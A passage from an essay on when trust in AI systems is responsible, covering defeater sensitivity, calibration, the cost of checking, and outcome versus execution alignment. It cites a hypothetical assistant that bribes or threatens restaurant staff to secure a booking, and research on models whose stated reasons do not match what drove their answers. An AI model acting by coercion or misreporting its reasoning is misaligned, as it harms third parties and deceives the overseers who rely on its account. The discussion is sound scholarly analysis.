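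If the output is an instrument reading, Helen needs positive reasons from the start. On Ernest Sosa's account, the instrument must be reliable, and the user must have good grounds for assuming so, such as her own experience with it or other people's reports. Reductionists ask something similar of listeners.

Iizuka amends Sosa's account by requiring an instrument to be stable, so that its output varies with the facts in a constant way that the user has learned. A clock that is always ten minutes fast never shows the right time, but an owner who knows this can still tell the time from it. Iizuka also thinks we should distinguish testifiers from instruments by how the user takes the output, not by what the source is. Someone who believes a chatbot's statement as it stands is treating the chatbot as a testifier. A translator who knows that the chatbot renders a philosophical term as the word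 for losing a lawsuit, and changes it back, is treating it as an instrument. People can also treat each other as instruments. According to a well-known story, the investor Joseph Kennedy sold his shares after a shoeshine boy recommended some to him, because he took this as a sign that prices would soon fall.

These two ways of using a chatbot have different defeaters. If Helen takes the answer at face value, she must watch for signs that it is false or that the chatbot is poor on the subject, so a constant error is a defeater for her. The same error does the translator no harm, because she corrects for it, but she must watch for changes. If the company repairs the fault without telling her, the chatbot becomes more accurate and her corrected translations become wrong. An announcement of a new version would therefore be an undercutting defeater for her, though it might give Helen more reason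 to trust the chatbot.

The preemption debate does not depend on the answer. Zagzebski allows that a satellite navigation system can be an authority, although she thinks authority between people is stronger because it also involves trust between them.

Iizuka raises a practical worry about people who take chatbots at face value. Programmers have known since the 1960s about the ELIZA effect, in which people project human characteristics onto a program. A user who unconsciously treats a chatbot as a person may miss the failings particular to chatbots because they are watching for human ones.

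*Belief Revision in Human-LLM Communication*, by Yuan, Allott and Kissine, describes an experiment designed to test whether people revise their beliefs differently when the source is an AI rather than a person. Participants first judge general-knowledge statements true or false and rate their confidence in each judgment from 0 to 100. They then see each statement again with two conflicting answers, one labelled "generative AI" and the other attributed to a human, and choose the one they agree with. The researchers tell some participants that the AI is more accurate, tell others that the human is, and give the rest no information about accuracy. If people respond only to accuracy, the labels should make no difference.

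Yuan and colleagues completed a baseline with 100 people to choose 28 statements. They planned the main experiment for 180 people but have reported no results from it. Even a clear result would leave part of Helen's question open, because she had only the chatbot's answer at home, while participants in the second phase see an AI and a human take opposite sides on every statement. A participant who changes her mind therefore always has one source that agrees with her and one that disagrees.

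## What makes a user's trust sensitive to defeaters

Goldberg's complaint was that Polyanna would have believed Erika whatever reasons there were to doubt her. The same complaint may apply to a user who has accepted a long run of correct answers from a chatbot. The user's record does not show whether she would have reacted to a warning, because she never saw one.

*Defeater sensitivity* is the disposition that Polyanna lacks. A user's trust in an AI system is sensitive to defeaters if and only if

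1. her trust would fall by a fitting amount if a defeater were present and within her reach, and
2. her trust would not fall if no defeater were present.

This wording is a reconstruction. It combines what Goldberg demands of hearers with Simion's test for which facts a person is in a position to know, and applies the result to machines.

The condition covers only defeaters "within her reach", so Helen does not fail it by ignoring a test report that never left the company. How much she should lower her confidence depends on the defeater. A leaflet that contradicts the answer should lower it much further than the news that her source misunderstood the question.

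The second requirement excludes people who lose trust for no good reason. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes how he stopped trusting other drivers after one of them swerved across a country road and hit him head-on. He would have rated the average driver's goodwill the same before and after the crash, but afterwards he could not stop worrying.

Defeaters can be misleading. If the notice above Helen's chat window is out of date, a user who is sensitive to defeaters will trust a good answer less because of the notice. Sensitivity to defeaters is therefore different from the ability to tell true answers from false ones, although the two usually go together.

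### Access, recognition and revision

To respond to a defeater, Helen has to encounter it, see that it counts against the answer, and then trust the answer less.

Access fails if the leaflet stays folded in the box, or if Helen closes the notice before reading it. If the company made the notice hard to find, the company is at fault, but Helen is in just as much danger.

Helen fails to recognise a defeater if she reads a notice that the chatbot confuses medicines with similar names but doesn't know that another medicine has a name similar to that of her own tablets. A pharmacist who read the same notice might think of the other medicine at once. Helen can also mistake something irrelevant, such as a slow reply, for a sign that the answer is wrong.

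Revision fails if Helen understands all this and takes the remedy anyway. Nguyen points out that trust often does not follow a person's reasons. A novice climber may know that modern ropes do not break in ordinary use and still be unable to trust one. His example is about failing to trust, but a person can also keep trusting something despite good reasons not to. Helen can also revise too much, for example by giving up the chatbot for recipes and train times because it was wrong about one cold remedy.

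Small failures at each step add up. A user who completes each step 93% of the time, given that she has completed the earlier ones, responds to only about 80% of the defeaters within her reach. Where she fails also matters, because a larger warning will do little for someone who already sees the warning but does not understand what it implies for her tablets.

### Defeaters at the task, domain and system levels

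Defeaters fall into the same three levels as trust.

| Level | What Helen trusts | What a defeater is about | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | This answer about the cold remedy | This answer | The leaflet contradicts it |
| Domain | The chatbot's answers about medicines | How well the chatbot handles a subject or kind of work | It often confuses medicines with similar names |
| System | The chatbot in general and the company that runs it | How the system works overall, or what its operators want and do | A newspaper shows that the company trained it to agree with users |

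On this proposal, responsible trust must be sensitive to defeaters at every level. The three-level version is also a reconstruction, although several writers draw parts of the distinction. Goldhaber's *The Levels of Trust* separates object, process and system levels of trust in AI advisers. At the object level, a user considers whether one or more answers are true, reliable and complete. This level includes both Helen's single answer and the chatbot's record, which the table separates because a chatbot's record can differ so much between subjects.

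In *Contextual Trust*, Kearns (2022) gives an everyday example of trust limited to one domain. He lent his car to a friend who had recently got an American driving licence, and the friend drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco. It turned out that the friend had got his licence in a quiet suburb. Kearns still lets him drive alone in the suburbs but goes with him in the city. He concludes that trust is a relation with four parts, in which A trusts B to do X in context C.

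Kearns responded well to the near-crash, but the suburban licence was already a reason for doubt before it happened. He might have learned about the licence by asking. On Simion's test, it was probably out of his reach until he asked, since he was only in a position to come to know about it. A user who learns which subjects a chatbot handles badly only by acting on its bad answers is in much the same position, and she may be harmed more than he was.

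A user can trust a system in one domain and distrust it in another. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) object to treating trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. They think it is appropriate to trust a system with the tasks it was trained for and to distrust it with other tasks.

Paaßen and colleagues' main example concerns the system level. A health insurer uses an AI system to score people's risk of future illness and raises premiums accordingly. They argue that a customer might be justified in distrusting the scores even if independent agencies had certified the system. One reason they give is that the insurer profits from overestimating risk. This incentive is an undercutting defeater even if the insurer does not overestimate risk, though a good enough certificate might defeat it in turn. Another is that machines should never make such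 high-stakes decisions. This may be a good reason to oppose the practice, but it is not a defeater for the score, because it has no bearing on whether the score is accurate.

Helen also has to judge how far a defeater extends. If the company has trained the chatbot to agree with its users, every answer becomes more doubtful, including the one about the cold remedy. A single wrong answer is slight evidence that the chatbot is unreliable on a whole subject. Nguyen imagines having good reason to think that a friend who knows everything about films is wrong about the cast of Ozu's *Late Spring*. He would question that claim but keep trusting the friend about films. If the friend kept making such mistakes, he would have a domain-level defeater, even though each mistake alone was minor.

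### Why calibrated trust can be insensitive

Research on AI-assisted decisions usually aims to calibrate trust, which means closing the gap between how trustworthy a system seems and how trustworthy it is. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, call this the dominant framing. In the simplest version, a user's trust is calibrated if its average level matches how often the system is right. Trust that is calibrated in this sense may not respond to defeaters at all.

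Suppose a defeating circumstance affects 5% of a chatbot's answers. For example, the question might name a medicine whose name closely resembles another's. The chatbot gets 60% of those answers wrong and 1% of the rest, so it is right 96.05% of the time (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.99). If a user is 96% confident in every answer, her trust is almost perfectly calibrated, but she is as confident in an answer with a 40% chance of being right as in one with a 99% chance.

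Two probabilities measure a user's sensitivity to defeaters. Let *h* be the probability that she withdraws trust when a defeater is present, and *f* the probability that she withdraws it when none is. For the user who trusts everything, both are zero. Suppose a second user has *h* = 0.80 and *f* = 0.05. Assume that her probability of withdrawing trust depends only on whether a defeater is present, not on whether the answer is right. For every 10,000 answers, the results are roughly as follows.

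| | Defeater present | No defeater | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Wrong answers | 300 | 95 | 395 |
| Answers the second user accepts | 100 | 9,025 | 9,125 |
| Wrong answers among those | 60 | 90 | 150 |

If *d* is the share of answers with a defeater, and *e*₁ and *e*₀ are the error rates with and without one, the error rate among the answers she accepts is

[*d*(1 − *h*)*e*₁ + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)*e*₀] / [*d*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)]

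which comes to about 1.65%, compared with 3.95% for the user who accepts everything.

The improvement comes from the difference between *h* and *f*. Someone who set aside the same number of answers at random would still have an error rate of 3.95% among the rest. Even a perfectly sensitive user, with *h* = 1 and *f* = 0, would get 1% wrong, because some errors come with no defeater. But about 630 of the 875 answers the second user sets aside are right. Whether her caution is worthwhile depends on how bad a mistake would be for her and how easily she can find the answer elsewhere.

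A defender of calibration can reply that users should match their confidence to the accuracy of each kind of answer, not to the overall average. A user who did this would be 40% confident when the defeater was present and 99% confident otherwise. This standard is much better, and a user who met it for every kind of answer she could tell apart would respond to these defeaters exactly as she should. But it assumes that she can tell the kinds apart, which requires access and recognition. Her calibration over a period also covers only the cases that occurred. If no near namesakes came up all year, a user who would have ignored the problem and a user who would have caught it could have identical records.

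Benk and Sokol object to calibration for a different reason. They argue that people often misapply it to "large-world" problems, where goals and possible situations are only partly known or unknowable. Helen's question about two medicines is well defined, but a question about whether to move to another country to look after a parent is not, and there is no success rate for her confidence to match. Defeater sensitivity is somewhat more useful here, because she can notice that the chatbot has assumed she has no children, and trust its advice less, without knowing any rates. But it is much harder to say how far her trust should fall, and nobody could estimate *h* and *f* for such questions.

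### Carter's two levels of good trust

Carter (2019), in *On behalf of a bi-level account of trust*, explains what a good truster has besides a good record. Following Ernest Sosa's work on knowledge, he treats trusting as a performance with an aim, like archery. Trust succeeds if the other party takes care of things as entrusted. A person is competent at trusting if her trust would succeed reliably enough when she is in proper shape and properly situated. She is in proper shape if her mind is working normally and nobody has manipulated her into trusting. She is properly situated if the risk, and the effort and skill the other party needs, are within normal bounds.

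Sosa's driver keeps his basic skill when he is drunk or the road is icy, but nobody would test it then. The word "would" in the definition of defeater sensitivity should likewise be restricted to suitable conditions. Helen may have the right disposition even if she misses a notice when she has a fever at three in the morning.

Competent trust can succeed by luck. In one of Carter's cases, Inspector Pazzi relies on Dr Fell, a museum curator who has always been trustworthy, to help him catch an art thief. The thief is Fell's lover, and Fell decides by a coin toss not to betray Pazzi. Pazzi trusted competently, but his trust succeeded because of the coin toss. Carter calls trust *apt* when it succeeds because of the truster's competence.

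Apt trust can still be fragile. In Carter's example, Mr X has read too many books about dealmaking and overrates his own charm. He trusts Mrs Y with some information in an ordinary situation, and she does not betray him. His trust is apt, but he would have trusted her just as readily with information she could sell for a fortune, and there his trust would not be reliable. Carter compares him to a basketball player who scores from within his range without knowing where it ends.

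The better kind of trust, which Carter calls *convictive*, is apt and guided by the truster's competent assessment of the risk that it would not be apt. Suppose Sherlock correctly judges that he is unlikely to go wrong in trusting Mrs Hudson but, because he is bored, flips a coin to decide whether to trust her. His trust is apt but not convictive, because his sound assessment did not influence his decision.

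The user who accepts everything from a chatbot that is right 96% of the time is rather like Mr X. Her trust nearly always succeeds, but she doesn't know where it would fail. A convictive truster would recognise that a question about similarly named medicines was outside her range. Carter's second level is therefore closest to sensitivity to domain-level defeaters.

Carter's account fits the leaflet less well. At the second level, the truster mainly monitors her own competence, but the leaflet is evidence about the remedy. Carter could say that responding to leaflets is part of first-level competence, but a user can reach a high success rate without doing so if her chatbot is good enough. His account also covers only trust between people. He sets aside trust in objects such as climbing ropes and car brakes, so applying the account to chatbots goes beyond what he defends.

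Carter also helps to limit what a responsible user has to think about. Suppose A lends money to B, who repays it online. Hackers could easily have stolen A's identity beforehand, which would have made repayment very hard, but they didn't. Carter holds that A isn't negligent if she takes it for granted that no theft occurred, even though she was lucky. Likewise, Helen need not consider whether intruders nearly tampered with her chatbot last night. But if they succeeded and the morning news reports it, she has a defeater.

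Trust can be *reflective* without being sensitive to defeaters. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes a scheme by Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò in which simple trust is a willingness to rely on an agent without assessing how reliable it is at the specific task. In reflective trust, the truster hands over a decision only after making that assessment. A hospital might assess a diagnostic system carefully before buying it and then never look at its performance again. The hospital would have had a good reason to trust the system at first, but it would have no way of noticing later evidence against trusting it.

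### Whether trust leaves room for questioning

Nguyen's account of trust seems to make defeater-sensitive trust impossible. On his view, to trust something to do a job is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will do it. Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept immediately that it will do the job, and to deflect questions about that acceptance. Nguyen quotes a manual that warns trail runners not to trust wooden bridges and stiles. A runner who slows down and tests a bridge may still have to rely on it, but she does not trust it. A user who examines every answer would likewise rely on her chatbot without trusting it.

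Nguyen thinks people need the unquestioning attitude because their attention is limited. When a soldier in a close unit shouts "Duck!", the others duck at once, and they would lose that speed if they stopped to consider whether he was usually right. On Nguyen's account, removing checks makes people both faster and more vulnerable. A critic can conclude that a user has to choose between trusting and staying alert to defeaters.

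Nguyen does not draw this conclusion. He says that the attitude is defeasible, though defeating it takes stronger reasons than would ordinarily count against a belief. He also says that a person can ask general questions about something and still trust it. In his example, Esi studies how memory fails and applies her findings to herself, but she never questions her memory of what she had for breakfast.

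*Caveat Usor* applies this idea to AI, defining vigilance toward an AI system as a disposition to suspend the unquestioning attitude, perhaps temporarily, when signs of malfunction or unreliability appear. Like the monitoring that Fricker asks of hearers, this vigilance does not involve actively searching for such signs, which the paper agrees would be incompatible with trust. Helen can be ready to react to the leaflet without thinking about the chatbot's reliability, much as a driver can listen to the radio and still brake when a child runs into the road.

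Carter has another way to avoid the conflict. Unlike a parent who spends an evening out watching the babysitter through a hidden camera, a convictive truster mainly monitors herself. She can ask whether she tends to be too trusting, which doesn't require checking up on anyone else.

A critic might still say that defeater-sensitive users are better described as being in what Nguyen calls non-trust, a neutral state between trust and distrust. He is in this state on an ordinary hiking path, where he may walk for some time without thinking about the ground but doesn't tend to resist thinking about it if it gets bumpy. Trust in his sense has some inertia, so a person who trusts will ignore some real but weak defeaters.

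Ignoring one weak defeater usually does little harm. If it would only lower Helen's confidence from 99% to 98%, she would probably act the same way. But weak defeaters accumulate. Suppose Helen thinks there is a 5% chance that the chatbot is poor on medicines, and then sees five independent signs, each twice as likely if the chatbot is poor on medicines as if it is not. Together they should raise the chance to about 63%. If she dismisses each one as too slight, she will stay at 5%. Trust with some inertia can meet the condition only if she keeps some count of the signs she has dismissed.

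Standing readiness also doesn't help when no sign appears. Nguyen warns that the basic functions of Google Search could change without its users knowing, and calls people technologically gullible if they are too quick to build new technology into how they think and act. A driver will see the child in the road, but a chatbot's false answer about a medicine may look just like a true one. Helen may find the defeater only if she looks for it now and then, so the reply in *Caveat Usor* is incomplete for AI. Occasional checks take time, but they need not destroy trust, since Nguyen's attitude is a general disposition that can survive interruptions.

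### The cost of checking

People use chatbots largely to save effort, and a user who verified every answer would save none. In *Epistemic vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have a set of mental mechanisms that keep communication advantageous despite the risk of misinformation. They add that whether vigilance about other people's competence is worthwhile depends on how much effort it takes and how reliable it is.

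The objection is strong against constant checking but much weaker against checking in response to defeaters. In the example of the 10,000 answers, someone who checks everything makes about 25 checks for each error she catches. The second user, if she checks only the answers she no longer trusts, makes between three and four.

Whether a user should check an answer also depends on the stakes. If a check always reveals the truth, it is worth making whenever the probability of an error times the harm it would do exceeds the trouble of checking. A mistake would have to be more than about 1.7 times as bad as the trouble of checking when the defeater is present, and more than 100 times as bad when it is absent. A dangerous reaction between two medicines is probably worse than a hundred telephone calls to a pharmacist. If so, Helen should have checked the answer about the cold remedy even though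 no defeater had appeared, and checking would not mean that her trust had fallen for no reason.

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, model what happens when many users decide how often to check and developers respond. They define trust as reduced monitoring. Users and developers meet repeatedly, and a developer supplies either safe AI, at an extra cost, or unsafe AI, at the risk of a penalty. Each check costs the user something. Users follow one of five strategies:

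- They always use the system and never check.
- They never use it.
- They start by using it, check every round, and continue only if the developer's last product was safe.
- They do the same until they have seen a set number of safe rounds in a row, then use the system unconditionally and check only occasionally. If they find something unsafe, they go back to checking every round.
- They check every round until they have seen a set number of unsafe rounds in a row, then stop using the system, looking only occasionally to see whether it has improved.

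The fourth strategy is close to defeater-sensitive trust. In the main simulations, each pairing lasts ten rounds, and users with this strategy start to trust a developer after three safe rounds, then check a quarter of the time. With a safe developer, they check a little under half as often as users who check every round. But they would take four rounds on average to notice if a trusted developer became unsafe.

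Bashir and colleagues find three stable long-run outcomes: developers supply unsafe AI and nobody uses it, they supply unsafe AI and nearly everybody uses it, or they supply safe AI and nearly everybody uses it. They conclude that the safe outcome arises when the penalty for unsafe AI exceeds the extra cost of safety and the cost of checking is low enough for users to check at least occasionally. When the cost of checking was low in their simulations, developers soon supplied safe AI. At a moderate cost, safety rose and fell in cycles. At a high cost, users at first stopped checking, developers took advantage by supplying unsafe AI, and users then gave up on it. The penalty in these simulations was only a fifth of the extra cost of safety, so low-cost checking seems to have kept developers supplying safe AI without much legal pressure, at least while the simulations ran.

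Herbert argues that monitoring adds nothing when most of what people say is true, but one person's monitoring may be redundant only because other people are still monitoring. As long as developers are safe, a user who never checks does slightly better than one who does, because she gets the same product for less effort. If everyone stopped checking, though, developers would lose much of their reason to be safe. Sperber (2013) similarly argues in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* that people's honesty in conversation is largely an effect of their hearers' vigilance.

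In the model, a developer is either safe or unsafe, so no system can be good at recipes and bad at medicines. The results therefore bear mainly on trust at the system level. Bashir and colleagues also leave out differences in users' ability to monitor and incidents that are only partly visible. Users in the model never misunderstand what they find, so recognition always succeeds.

The model also gives Helen little personal reason to check, because a company with millions of users will not notice whether she does. She still has her own safety to consider, and for that she needs checks she can manage. Bashir and colleagues recommend reducing the effort through standard documentation, accessible audits and independent evaluations, which companies and regulators can provide far more easily than she can.

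## The argument that good outcomes do not make trust responsible

Most of the checks Helen can manage show only whether an answer was right. She can phone the pharmacist about the cold remedy this month and about a sleeping tablet the next. After a few years she may have a list of fifty answers from the chatbot, all correct. There is an argument that even this list does not make her trust responsible, because it does not show how the chatbot arrived at its answers.

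### Outcome and execution

The argument uses a distinction from research on *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want them to or as they should. Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, imagines that Peter asks his AI assistant, Adam, to book a table at his wife's favourite restaurant for their anniversary. Peter then receives emails from both Adam and the restaurant confirming the booking. This is *outcome alignment*, since Peter accepts the result as a solution to the task. But Adam may have bribed the staff or threatened the shift manager. If so, Adam lacked *execution alignment*, even though Peter got the table he wanted.

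Whose standards count is a separate question. If Peter did not mind the threat, Adam would match Peter's wishes in both outcome and execution, though most other people would condemn the execution.

In Baum's account, execution covers both the means a system uses, such as the bribe, and the reasons for which it acts. A waiter could witness a bribe, but nobody at the restaurant could observe Adam's reasons. For a chatbot that only answers questions, or a program that reads medical scans, execution is almost entirely about reasons, or more exactly about which features of the question or image the output depends on. Baum expects systems that merely learn acceptable behaviour from rewards to be fragile in new situations.

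Baum does not discuss trust. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) makes the related argument that we should judge a system's alignment against a target fixed in advance, not by its results. His reason is that an aligned system may do harm by accident, and a misaligned one may happen to do none. He compares this to negligence law, in which courts judge a person by what she could have known when she acted, not by how things turned out. Whether trust is responsible likewise depends on what the person could have known when she trusted the system.

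### The argument in steps

Combining Baum's distinction with the requirement of defeater sensitivity gives the following argument, which is a reconstruction:

1. A user trusts an AI system responsibly only if her trust is sensitive to defeaters.
2. Which facts are defeaters depends partly on how the system reaches its outputs.
3. Systems that reach their outputs in different ways can have the same record of good outcomes.
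4. So a record of good outcomes leaves open which facts are defeaters.
5. A user who has only that record cannot make her trust respond to the right facts, except by luck.
6. So outcome alignment cannot by itself make trust responsible.

Lange supports something close to premise 1 when he says that deferring to an AI system becomes irrational if the system fails to accommodate defeaters that a competent human would recognise, although his requirement applies to the system rather than the user. Reliabilists will reject premise 1 because they hold that a reliable enough process justifies trust whether or not the user could notice its failures. But Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, extend a reliabilist view and still conclude that assessing reliability responsibly requires a justification internal to the person.

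Premise 2 holds for undercutting defeaters but not for rebutting ones. A leaflet that contradicts the chatbot counts against its answer no matter how the chatbot produced it, so Helen can respond to the leaflet without knowing anything about execution. But she may need to know something about execution to decide whether a software update or an unusual phrasing of her question matters.

On premise 3, Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) argue in *Norms at a Price* that the behaviour that trainers score never determines what a model has learned, because different policies can produce that same behaviour and still differ in other situations.

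### Two systems and a thousand scans

Suppose a hospital tests two systems on the same 1,000 scans. Three hundred show a tumour, and these all come from a cancer centre whose scanner leaves a small mark in the corner of every image. The other 700 show healthy tissue and come from a clinic whose scanner leaves no mark. The *shape system* looks for the outline of a tumour, and the *mark system* looks for the mark. Both classify all 1,000 scans correctly.

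A doctor who sees only the verdicts cannot tell which system she has. If R is the record of 1,000 correct verdicts, then

Pr(R | shape system) / Pr(R | mark system) = 1

The record is strong evidence that her system does not guess, but it does not favour the shape system over the mark system. If she thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance her system went by the mark and a 90% chance it went by the shape, she should think the same afterwards, and another million scans from the same two machines would not change this.

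The cancer centre then buys a new scanner, which takes equally clear pictures but leaves no mark. Of the next 1,000 patients, 300 again have tumours. The shape system is right about all 1,000. The mark system classifies everyone as healthy, so it is right about 700 and misses every tumour. The new scanner undercuts the mark system's verdicts but not the shape system's.

Premise 5 is a little too strong, because a doctor who knows only the verdicts can hedge. Given her 10% suspicion, she should expect about 730 healthy verdicts among the next 1,000 patients (0.9 × 700 + 0.1 × 1,000), and 700 of them to be right. Her confidence in a healthy verdict should therefore fall from about 100% to about 96%. On Simion's probabilistic account, the new scanner is a defeater for this doctor whichever system she has, and she responds to it correctly by lowering her confidence to that level. But 96% is too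 low for the shape system, whose healthy verdicts are still always right, and far too high for the mark system, whose healthy verdicts are now right only 70% of the time.

She can also hedge only if she has thought of the scanner. The system might instead rely on the brightness of the image, the age of the patient or the typeface on the label, and she cannot learn from the correct verdicts which of these to watch. She will often lose trust for no good reason if she trusts the system less whenever anything changes, but she will miss the new scanner if she ignores all changes.

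According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), many machine learning models do extremely well in training and then fail in use, either because conditions change or because the model exploits confounding information, as the mark system does. Users are unlikely to become more careful on their own. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence warrants. Satisfactory use increases reliance, and severe failures may be too rare to reduce it. In the example, each correct verdict is likely to make the doctor more comfortable with her system without making it any less likely that the system goes by the mark.

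An easy way to tell the two systems apart is to cover the corner of each image and run the test again. The mark system would call the 300 tumours healthy, and the shape system would not. This is still a test of outcomes, so a defender of outcomes can say that the mark system was never outcome-aligned. Baum's definitions partly support this reply, because they measure alignment by a system's behaviour across all the relevant contexts, not only those that have come up so far. If outcome alignment requires correct verdicts on images from every scanner the hospital might buy, the mark system does not have it.

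The argument holds if it is about the outcomes a user has as evidence, which always come from a limited set of conditions. Covering the corner of an image to test whether a model relies on it also requires someone to suspect that corner first. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* assigns the work of evaluating a model to its developers and the authorities that use it, since this takes statistical and computational skills that the people subject to the model's decisions usually lack.

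### Correct verdicts with the wrong reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured a similar gap in *reward models*, AI systems that judge other systems' answers so that developers can use the judgments in training. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, they took 1,000 cases in which human experts had compared two answers to the same request and explained which was better. They used a language model to break each explanation into three to seven separate points, then had the models under test choose the better answer and list their reasons.

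Another language model compared the two lists. It gave each of the experts' points a score from 0, if the tested model had missed it, to 1, if the model had fully matched it. Each of the model's reasons could count toward only one point, so a single vague reason could not match everything. *Rationale consistency* is the average share of the experts' points that a model recovers:

RC = (1/N) × Σₖ (Sₖ / nₖ)

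Here N is the number of cases, nₖ is the number of points the experts made in case k, and Sₖ is the highest total score of any one-to-one matching of the two lists.

In one case, a user asked for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred the set that named the game and kept to the limit. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, chose the same set, but o3 recovered three of the experts' four points and o3-mini recovered none. Instead, o3-mini gave the set credit for its emojis and for a heading that said the advertisements were under 100 characters, without checking whether they were. The heading plays the same part as the mark on the scans, because relying on it fails once someone writes it above an advertisement that is too long.

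Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. These models are no longer among the strongest, so the scores may not apply to current models.

The researchers also trained models in two ways. The first rewarded a model for choosing the answer the experts preferred. The second multiplied the model's score for its choice by its score for its reasons, so a correct choice with no matching reasons received no reward.

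| Rationale consistency | Before training | Trained on verdicts only | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experts' comparisons | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Separate creative-writing comparisons | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from about 18% to 62%. Yet training on verdicts alone and training on both verdicts and reasons earned almost the same reward for correct verdicts, so a developer who watched only the verdicts during training would have seen little difference. But on new material from JudgeBench, a test of judging difficult answers, the larger of the two models scored 75.7% after training on verdicts alone and 82.0% after training on both.

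Rationale consistency measures the reasons a model gives, which may not be the ones that produced its verdict. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. The models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent-looking argument each time. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models reason, describes models that changed their answers when experimenters reordered multiple-choice options, then justified the new answers without mentioning the order. The measure can also be unfair, because it gives no credit for a good reason that the experts overlooked. Still, the better score on JudgeBench suggests that training on reasons changed more than the models' wording.

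### Whether execution alignment would be enough

Suppose the hospital buys the shape system, which judges tumours by a feature that really indicates them. That is a fact about the system, and the doctor may not know it. If she would have trusted the mark system just as readily, she is like Goldberg's Polyanna. The shape system also has its own defeaters. For example, a new scanner that slightly stretched every image would undercut its verdicts, and she would not know that this mattered.

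Execution alignment isn't strictly necessary either. Suppose a technician has discovered that the mark system classifies scans by the mark. She knows that its verdict indicates only which building a scan came from, but also that, for now, the cancer centre scans only patients with tumours and the clinic scans only healthy ones. She would stop relying on the system as soon as either fact changed or the centre replaced its scanner. Her reliance is responsible in the same way as telling the time from a clock she knows is ten minutes fast.

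Unlike the doctor, the technician knows the conditions under which the verdicts go wrong. Execution alignment makes these conditions easier to guess. A doctor knows many of the things that can disguise a tumour's shape, because they disguise it from her too, but she would be unlikely to think of a mark in the corner. This is a good reason to want AI systems that reason in ways their users recognise.

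### AI that reasons as its users do

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning*, argue that developers should learn to build systems that reason as their users would with enough time and information, and that report this reasoning truthfully. They call this *cognitive alignment*. In one example, a hospital requires a physician to let an AI system decide which dying patient receives a kidney. She might choose a system that decides as she would when calm and rested, or one that makes similar decisions by a method she understands but finds foreign. They think the first may be the only kind some people will allow to act for them when the stakes are high, though they do not claim it is always better.

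Part of their case is close to the argument about defeaters. They cite research in which users said they wanted to know a system's rationale so that they could predict where it might fail. They also cite a study in which dermatologists trusted a system for diagnosing melanoma more when its explanations overlapped more with their own. The second finding is less reassuring, because a doctor who shares a system's reasoning is probably prone to the same errors. As with Goldman's experts who are not independent, the system's agreement gives her little extra evidence.

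Keswani and colleagues also surveyed 150 people in the United States, leaving out eight who had taken unusually little or unusually long time. They described three kinds of AI system:

- One cannot accurately say how it reached its output.
- One reports its reasoning accurately, but the reasoning may feel foreign.
- One reports its reasoning accurately and reasons as a thoughtful, informed person would.

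The researchers told participants to assume all three systems were equally accurate. About 87% could imagine situations where they would prefer the system with human-like reasoning. When the researchers listed 16 uses, a statistically significant majority preferred it for five, including advice on moral dilemmas, decisions about bail and the choice of military targets. For fixing software, assessing investment risk and spotting card fraud, participants leaned toward the system whose reasoning was unfamiliar but accurately reported.

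Participants also rated, from 0 to 5, how much various qualities would increase their trust at low and at high stakes. Higher stakes raised the average rating of a clear explanation by 0.80, of correcting the user's own biases by 0.76, and of accuracy by 0.65. They also raised the rating of deciding as the user would, but by only 0.37.

A survey like this shows what people prefer, which may differ from what would justify their trust. Assuming equal accuracy also removes the difficulty in the scan example, where the two systems are equally accurate only until the scanner changes. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy is among the most important criteria, and that a dramatic difference in accuracy could be reason enough to prefer one system. They claim that people have further needs that current methods do not meet.

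They describe two obstacles to meeting those needs. One is that developers often cannot verify that a system's explanation matches the process behind its output. The other is that systems that predict people's choices may not choose as people do. Many models of human decisions assume that people add up weighted considerations, but people in interviews often describe cut-offs. For instance, a physician might refuse to transplant a kidney when the chance of survival is below a certain level, however long the patient has waited. A model that adds up weights could match nearly all her past choices and still recommend a transplant below that level for a patient who has waited a very long time.

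A system need not copy its user in every respect. Keswani and colleagues describe research in which military medics were willing to leave treatment decisions to colleagues who accepted more or less personal risk than they did, as long as the difference was within a professional range. Medics who ignored group membership were often unwilling to leave decisions to a colleague who favoured patients from his own group. If users judge AI systems the same way, they may accept a system that gives a proper consideration more or less weight than they would, but not one that relies on an improper consideration.

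### Agreeing with a decision and agreeing with its reasons

Two advisers can recommend the same thing for different reasons. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a parent choosing between a promotion and more time with the children. One chatbot advises the parent to keep the family time because being there is how you care for your children. Another gives the same advice because turning down this offer leaves the parent free for a bigger one later. If the company then announces that there will be no bigger offers, only the second chatbot's advice loses its support.

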